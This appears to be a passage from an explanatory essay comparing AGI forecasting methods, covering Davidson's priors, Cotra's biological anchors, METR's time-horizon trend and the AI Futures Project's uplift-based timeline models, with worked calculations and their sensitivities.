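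The isolated forecaster would also hear that computation has grown much faster than Davidson expected. By 2025 the largest known training run had used over a thousand times as much as GPT-3. In the version that compares research with computation, that increase counts as about 35 trials. Davidson had expected about 37 by 2036 if the largest run cost $100 million, so nearly that many had taken place within five years without producing AGI. If computation grows another thousandfold by 2036, this version gives AGI a chance of about 6% over those years, slightly less than the 7% it gave in 2021, because the growth in effort offsets much of the effect of the extra failures.

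### Adding evidence about AI systems

Davidson intended the 8% only as a starting point. He thought the forecast for the next few years should be lower because existing systems were weak. In 2021 he named four things that AI couldn't do nearly as well as people: being a good parent, running a company, writing a novel and conducting scientific research. He wrote in the Open Philanthropy report that how far to lower the forecast depends on the size of the gap, how quickly systems are improving, how steady the improvement will be, and how confident we are in those judgments.

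Some of that gap has closed. AI agents have since settled open mathematical questions with computer-checked proofs, learned unfamiliar games from scratch, and worked independently for many hours. But the AI-run shop in San Francisco lost money, and AI systems still often fail at long tasks and struggle to build on what they learned in earlier tasks.

To include this evidence in the forecast, we have to estimate how likely it would be if AGI were near and if it were far away. In the basic model, as of the end of 2026, AGI has a 2.6% chance of arriving by 2036, a 9.3% chance of arriving between 2037 and 2076, and an 88% chance of arriving later or never. In the next table, we multiply each probability by the relative likelihood of the evidence and scale the results to add up to 100%. The likelihoods are only illustrative.

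| How likely the evidence is, compared with a world where AGI comes after 2076 | By 2036 | 2037–2076 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same in every case | 3% | 9% | 88% |
| 5 times as likely if AGI comes by 2076 | 9% | 31% | 60% |
| 50 times as likely if AGI comes by 2076 | 19% | 68% | 13% |
| 150 times if it comes by 2036, 50 times if between 2037 and 2076 | 42% | 49% | 9% |

The achievements of the past few years would be surprising if AGI were still centuries away, so a likelihood ratio well above one seems reasonable. That makes 8% too low as the overall probability of AGI by 2036. But even if the evidence ruled out every date after 2076, that probability would rise only to 22%, because the model assigns much more probability to the forty years after 2036 than to the ten years before it.

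To go higher, a forecaster needs evidence that favors the next ten years over the following forty. The forecaster therefore has to judge how much work remains on memory, reliability and other weaknesses, and how quickly researchers will do it. A forecaster who thinks most of the work is finished could reasonably land near the bottom row of the table, while one who thinks several hard problems remain might stay below 10%. In Davidson's method, the estimate of the fraction comes after the prior, but a forecaster who wants an overall probability for 2036 still has to make at least a rough one.

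## Do forecasts from compute and trends avoid the fraction?

Some forecasters try to measure how much progress remains before AGI instead of relying on judgment. They choose a quantity that has grown steadily, decide how much of it AGI requires, and calculate when it will reach that amount. The most influential forecasts of this kind are based on either the computation used to train an AI system or the length of the tasks the system can complete.

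### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, shared a draft report on when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method became known as "biological anchors" because she estimated the necessary computation from the human brain and from evolution. She then asked when an AI developer could afford that much. The model has four parts:

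1. how much computation it would take to train such an AI with the algorithms of 2020
2. how fast better algorithms reduce that amount (Cotra assumed it would halve every two to three years)
3. how fast computation gets cheaper (its price halves about every two and a half years)
4. how much a developer will spend on one training run ($1 billion in 2025, doubling every two years until it reaches 1% of the output of the largest national economy)

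The first part is the hardest to estimate. Cotra's anchors ranged from about 10^24 FLOP, the computation a brain performs while growing up, to 10^41 FLOP, the computation performed over evolution. Davidson used both in his own model. Cotra gave most weight to neural networks roughly as powerful as a human brain. The computation needed to train them depends on how long they have to wait for feedback. Someone balancing a broom learns within a second whether a movement worked, but someone running a company may wait months to see the result of a decision.

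For example, a network that performs 10^15 operations a second and learns from 100 trillion examples lasting one second each needs 10^29 FLOP. If the average example lasts 100,000 seconds, a little over a day, it needs 10^34. With round numbers close to Cotra's for the other three parts, a developer can afford the larger amount in 2042:

1. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP. By mid-2042 it buys 500 times as much, or 5 × 10^19.
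2. The largest training run costs about $400 billion, which buys 2 × 10^31 FLOP.
3. Better algorithms have cut the requirement by a factor of 500, from 10^34 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

Cotra made this comparison for the whole range of possible requirements and arrived at a median of about 2050.

### The error about algorithms

In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040. She changed about five things in the model, mostly because of further thought and discussion rather than events. Her largest error was in the rate of algorithmic progress, which she left mostly unchanged. When she wrote the report, the only study of that rate was the OpenAI study of image recognition that Davidson also used. It found a 44-fold gain in seven years, which means the computation needed halved about every 15 months. Cotra assumed slower progress than that. Ho and colleagues (2025) later estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI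 Benchmarks* that efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

The rate makes a big difference to the date when a developer can afford 10^34 FLOP:

| Algorithmic progress since 2020 | Date |
|---|---|
| Requirement halves every 2.5 years | 2042 |
| 44-fold gain every seven years | 2037 |
| Sixfold gain every year | 2028 |

The last date shows that one wrong input can move the answer by more than a decade even if the other inputs are about right, as Cotra's were. It isn't a forecast of AGI, since 10^34 is only one of many possible requirements and sixfold gains can't continue forever. Some critics suspect that Cotra would have adjusted something else if the correct rate had produced an alarmingly early date. That is hard to test, but she had little freedom in choosing the rate because she had only one study to draw on.

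The model doesn't take an estimate of how much of the research is done as an input, but once it has a requirement, it implies a fraction of the distance covered. The requirement of 10^34 FLOP is 10.5 factors of ten above GPT-3's training run. By the time of Grok 4, five years after GPT-3, the largest run had grown by 3.2 factors of ten. Better algorithms add another 0.6 at Cotra's rate, which means AI had come 36% of the way. They add 3.9 at the sixfold rate, which means it had come 68% of the way. Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress therefore also made the implied fraction too low. These percentages count factors of ten. Measured in plain FLOP, Grok 4 was only 0.04% of the way to the requirement, even at the faster rate.

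### The 2023 dialogue

Cotra debated her model with Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, in the written dialogue *AI Timelines* (2023). They forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, which is close to AGI without physical abilities. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 4 years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

Kokotajlo agreed with Cotra on the method but put the requirement a few factors of ten lower. He thought a model could learn almost everything from short examples, with a small amount of training on long tasks as a "cherry on top". He suggested 100 trillion predictions of the next moment and 100 million tasks of a million seconds (about 12 days) each. The long tasks add up to as many seconds as the short ones, so they only double the computation. For the brain-sized network in the example, the total is 2 × 10^29 FLOP. At Cotra's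 rates, a developer could afford that in 2030, 12 years before it could afford 10^34 FLOP.

If algorithms improved sixfold a year, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 4 × 10^30 FLOP in 2020 terms, or twenty times that requirement. Grok 4 wasn't AGI, so either the requirement was too low, the gains from algorithms were smaller than sixfold a year, or something besides computation was missing. Kokotajlo had partly allowed for this, since he said in the dialogue that the bottleneck over the next five years could well be tedious practical work and a lack of conviction at the AI companies.

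He also explained why he started from Cotra's model. In 2020 he had compared about half a dozen ways of forecasting AGI, including surveys of AI researchers, semi-informative priors and "Hanson's weird fractional progress model thingy". The more he thought about the alternatives, the worse they seemed, although he still gave them some weight. He ranked Hanson's method lower but gave no argument against it, and using Kokotajlo's preferred method still involves answering Hanson's question. Cotra said in the same conversation that forecasters should now ask how many more jumps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 AI would need. A forecaster who answers "four more" has estimated how much is left, measured in half-generations of language models.

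Cotra thought more jumps would be needed than Kokotajlo did, because models were poor at learning new things from their instructions alone and were easy to trip up with unusual inputs. She compared the second problem to self-driving cars, whose vision had seemed good enough years earlier except in rare situations.

Erdil accepted that his forecast would look much like Cotra's if computation were the main thing AGI needs. But he gave only a 50% chance that in thirty years he would think a model of that kind had captured most of what mattered. If it hadn't, he saw no other clear path to AGI, and his timeline became much longer. His median of 40 years would follow if, for example, AI had an 80% chance of automating remote work within 40 years when scaling is enough and a 20% chance when it isn't, since these average to 50%. For the case where scaling isn't enough, Erdil used the time one would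 expect for a technology that is possible but that nobody has a concrete plan for building. This is much the same starting point as that of Davidson's isolated forecaster.

Cotra replied that scaling covers many different paths, from agents built on language models to simulated evolution. At first, someone might have thought it equally likely that AI would get more interesting as computation grew or stay dull for lack of deep insights. She thought the evidence since then strongly favored the first possibility.

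Erdil also thought Kokotajlo allowed too little for unexpected delays. Kokotajlo answered that it makes no sense to halve the slope of a long-running trend, like the growth in computer power, because projects tend to run late. He is right about the slope, but delays can also happen while the trend holds steady if a requirement turns out to be larger than expected, as with self-driving cars.

About a year later, Cotra had substantially shortened her timeline because AI agents had improved at tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she expected. Erdil had shortened his from 40 years to 30, around the time he and Besiroglu were counting the major capabilities that AI still lacked. Kokotajlo still expected AGI in 2027.

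### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tries to measure the agents' progress that changed Cotra's mind. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, most of them in software, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how each system's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take people two hours, however long the system itself spends on them.

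According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or grew a little more than threefold each year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold each year, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once the type of training behind the recent gains took up a sizable share of developers' computation. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

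### How long is long enough?

To turn the trend into a date for AGI, a forecaster has to choose the horizon at which a system would count as AGI. If H is that horizon in hours and growth continues at the current rate, the wait in months is

3.6 × log₂(H / 27)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings needed. A work-month, about 167 hours, is 2.6 doublings away, and ten work-years, about 20,000 hours, are 9.5 doublings away. The table also gives dates for the older doubling time of seven months. All dates count from November 2026.

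| Required horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One work-month | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One work-year | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| Ten work-years | September 2029 | June 2032 |

Each choice also implies a fraction completed. A horizon of 27 hours is 16% of a work-month but 0.1% of ten work-years. If progress is counted in doublings from a one-minute horizon, AI has come 80% of the way to a work-month and 53% of the way to ten work-years. The one-minute starting point is arbitrary, and a different one would change the last two percentages.

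The choice of threshold matters much less here than in Hanson's method. Ten work-years is 120 times as long as a work-month, but using it as the threshold makes the AGI forecast only 25 months later. In the extrapolation from Hanson's own field, halving the fraction from 10% to 5% added 200 years. The difference comes entirely from the assumption of exponential growth. If the trend stopped at 100 hours, AI would never reach either threshold.

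Even a small change in pace from one doubling to the next has a large effect over many doublings. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, a horizon of ten work-years arrives in spring 2031 instead of September 2029. If each takes 10% less time, it arrives in October 2028, and the horizon becomes infinite by November 2029, because infinitely many doublings would take only 36 months in total. An AI that was at least as good as people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, since no task would be long enough to bring its success rate below 50%.

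The forecast date also depends on the success rate required. GPT-6 Astra had a 70-minute horizon at 80% reliability in September 2026, and the trend would reach a work-month at the same reliability about 26 months later, in late 2028. An employer who needed 99% would have to wait longer. But Lewis points out that for some achievements, such as scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative. An AI that proves one important theorem in a hundred attempts is extremely useful if a computer can check the proofs.

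### What the trend's defenders can say

Unlike an estimate of "5% of the way", a time horizon comes from tests that other people can rerun, and they can dispute the threshold for AGI without disputing the measurement. For example, a reader who thinks AGI requires a time horizon of a hundred work-years rather than ten can add 3.3 doublings and get a date about a year later.

Outsiders have reworked METR's analysis. METR treats the human time for each task as a known number, though it may come from only a few successful attempts, or from an estimate if nobody succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain. An error as large as the typical difference in speed between two people would change them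 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though at the current pace horizons grow by that much in only about four months. METR may also have used stronger people to time the harder tasks, a bias that the reanalysis couldn't test and that might affect the doubling time as well.

Doublings still differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If we don't count the roughly four doublings between 2 and 30 minutes, AI has come 41% of the way to ten work-years rather than 53%. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, which supports METR's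 choice of scale for tasks of a few hours but leaves open whether the pattern holds for tasks that take months.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, combines the two approaches. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group calling METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs." The group's model uses time horizons to estimate how much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) AI needs to automate coding. It then simulates how quickly developers will reach that amount, including the speedup from using AI in their own research.

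Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group has had trouble deciding what time horizon this corresponds to. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he thought necessary, at 80% reliability, from three years to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. With his doubling time of four months, that change brings the milestone forward by about six months. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly for this reason and partly because he now thought the trend was faster. Deciding from a good model that less remains is the same kind of judgment that Hanson asked researchers to make.

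By August the group no longer wanted to rely on time horizons alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it wasn't clear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They preferred to measure uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's central estimates were that uplift was 2, that the gain (uplift minus one) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of 20. On those estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so an Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

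A gain of 1 out of 19 is about 5%, the most common answer in Hanson's survey. The same fraction implied another 380 years there and implies less than two here because the two forecasts treat the pace differently.

A forecast based on uplift depends more on the current uplift than on the uplift required for the milestone. The full model puts the required uplift at 32 rather than 20, which would delay the milestone by only four months. But nobody is sure what the uplift is now. A METR study found a speedup of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4. Starting from 1.04 in August 2026, the simple calculation gives spring 2030, and starting from 4 it gives September 2027.

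The group also made a forecast from AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. The agreement is mildly reassuring, although the same people chose the inputs for all three. Members of the group disagreed about how long the tail of the distribution was. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, and he gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030. Lifland's median was January 2030, but he didn't reach 90% until October 2070.

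### The November revision

Less than three months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

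The forecasters now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At roughly that point, a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their simpler extrapolations mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

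One of these extrapolations projects AI's research taste, its skill at choosing which experiments to run. In the runs of the group's full model that matched METR's estimate, AI in September 2026 typically had the taste of a median human researcher. The forecast then depends on how far the median researcher is from the best one, which is an estimate of the remaining distance for a single skill and is hard to verify.

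Outsiders also can't check the most important new evidence for why the factor might be 1.7, though they can rerun the calculation from that number. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Tasks without checkable answers

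METR's tasks may also misrepresent the work that AGI would have to do. Developers can train AI by trial and error when a computer can check the answer, as in much of programming and mathematics. This is harder when success takes months to confirm or is hard to define, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without easily checked answers.

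METR tested this by adding tasks that require judgment. As Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, one task asked AI systems to design new AI tests, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Another asked them to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Epoch AI found something similar when it gave six models, including the two at the top of its own capabilities index, real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

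If AI were behind on such work by a fixed factor, the forecasts would need only a modest correction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. Dividing the 27-hour horizon by 33 moves the forecast date for a horizon of ten work-years from September 2029 to April 2031.

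But Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. If horizons on real work double only every seven months, the date moves to 2035. The pace on messy work therefore matters more than the current gap, but a few months of data from inside two companies is too little to establish that pace.

The trend will also get harder to check as horizons lengthen. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over $1 million. For 50 tasks of ten work-years each, the same procedure would take two million hours and, at the same hourly cost, over $600 million. If the specialists started now and worked normal hours, they would finish in late 2036, seven years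 after the date the trend gives for an AI that can do the same tasks.
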